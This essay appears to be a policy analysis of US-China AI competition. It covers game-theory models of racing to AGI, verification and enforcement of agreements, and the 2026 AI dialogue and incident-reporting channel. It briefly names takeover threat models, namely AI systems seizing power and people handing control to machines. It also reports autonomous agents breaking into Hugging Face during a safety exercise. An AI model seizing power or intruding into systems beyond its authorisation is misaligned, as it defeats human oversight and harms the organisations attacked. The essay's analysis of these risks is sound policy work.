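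Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of mistakes and suggest inspections by AI systems that could protect each side's secrets. This is sensible, but it makes their proposal depend on much the same technology as a verified agreement. They argue more convincingly that states will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. If so, better monitoring would be valuable even without a treaty, because it would give states fewer reasons to attack a harmless project.

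### Would even the winner lose?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters. With these payoffs, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, so each should race.

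Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is much more dangerous than these payoffs suggest, even for the winner. AI systems might seize power, or the people who control them might use them to dominate everyone else. Fear of being dominated might lead a rival to start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could also cause societies to collapse, and competition could gradually push people to hand over control to machines. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others. They also question whether the first state to build AGI could really dominate the rest. If it couldn't, winning and losing would both matter less.

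Suppose a lone advance causes each state 1.5 in expected damage and a race causes each 2.5. T then falls to 2.5, below C, and the game becomes a stag hunt. But R also falls, to −0.5, and S falls to −1.5 because holding back doesn't protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes. A state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race. They find such certainty implausible and argue that states can influence each other's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. If the game is a stag hunt, verification can provide much of that influence.

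Supporters of racing have a serious reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves. Safety research may need more capable models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI development might also slow safety research. If so, a pause improves safety less than it seems to, and C is lower than 3. The disagreement is then largely about how much researchers could learn about safety from the models they already have.

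### Doubts about enforcement

Even with perfect verification, a state would only learn that its rival had cheated. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study and assume strong political support for an agreement, so their generally hopeful conclusions don't resolve doubts about either. Vaynman and Volpe, who place military AI in the dead zone, think the obstacles are insurmountable. Sceptics can also argue that a state that gained a decisive lead by cheating would have little to fear from any penalty.

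That objection is strong if states wait to start an agreement until a single training run could decide the contest. If they start earlier, a state that is cheated can still restart its own programme, and may also have milder penalties available. For example, the United States could stop selling chips to China after a small violation and resume sales once China complied, on the model of the Iran agreement. But that penalty will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

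The leading state may also prefer to race. In September Trump said that China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", the Jamaica Gleaner reported. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Each state can therefore see a reason to keep racing that better monitoring alone would not remove.

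### The September agreement and the incident channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. While there, they also set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and their governments then announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that Washington called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November".

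The channel leaves both countries free to build whatever they like and gives neither a way to check what the other reports. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

An alert between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorised access would be a likely reason for an alert. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies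 report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

An explanation that arrives after the damage is weak evidence of an accident, since a deliberate attacker would offer the same explanation. An early warning is more convincing because it gives the victim time to defend itself. Suppose half of all such intrusions are deliberate, and that a government sends an early warning in 70 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. The victim can then be 93 per cent confident that an intrusion was an accident if a warning came, but only 24 per cent confident if none did. The channel might therefore reduce false alarms, as earlier military hotlines could, but silence would become more suspicious, and a government that was slow to discover its own company's accident could be wrongly suspected of an attack.

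Warnings can also reveal secrets, because a useful account of how a model escaped control includes some information about what the model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could eventually help with verification, since rivals need to agree on what a test result means. But exchanging them doesn't give either side the right to test the other's models.

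Chinese plans for the next session were more detailed. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described them in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The last item would take the channel a step beyond non-binding talk, although a penalty for not reporting would be hard to apply to an incident the other side never learned about.

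Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control.

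As Bessent describes it, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult under any definition of human control, because an outside observer sees the same missile whether a person or a program chose the target.

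Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a marked change from September, when he had ruled out slowing down. He gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Beijing said the new limits broke the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but it kept to the trade truce for the time being.

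Military talks also made some progress. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and dangerous encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month. In September the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing accidents, but it was still unfinished in November. Progress was slow partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

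The two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether the session had taken place, and no results were publicly known. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Florida.
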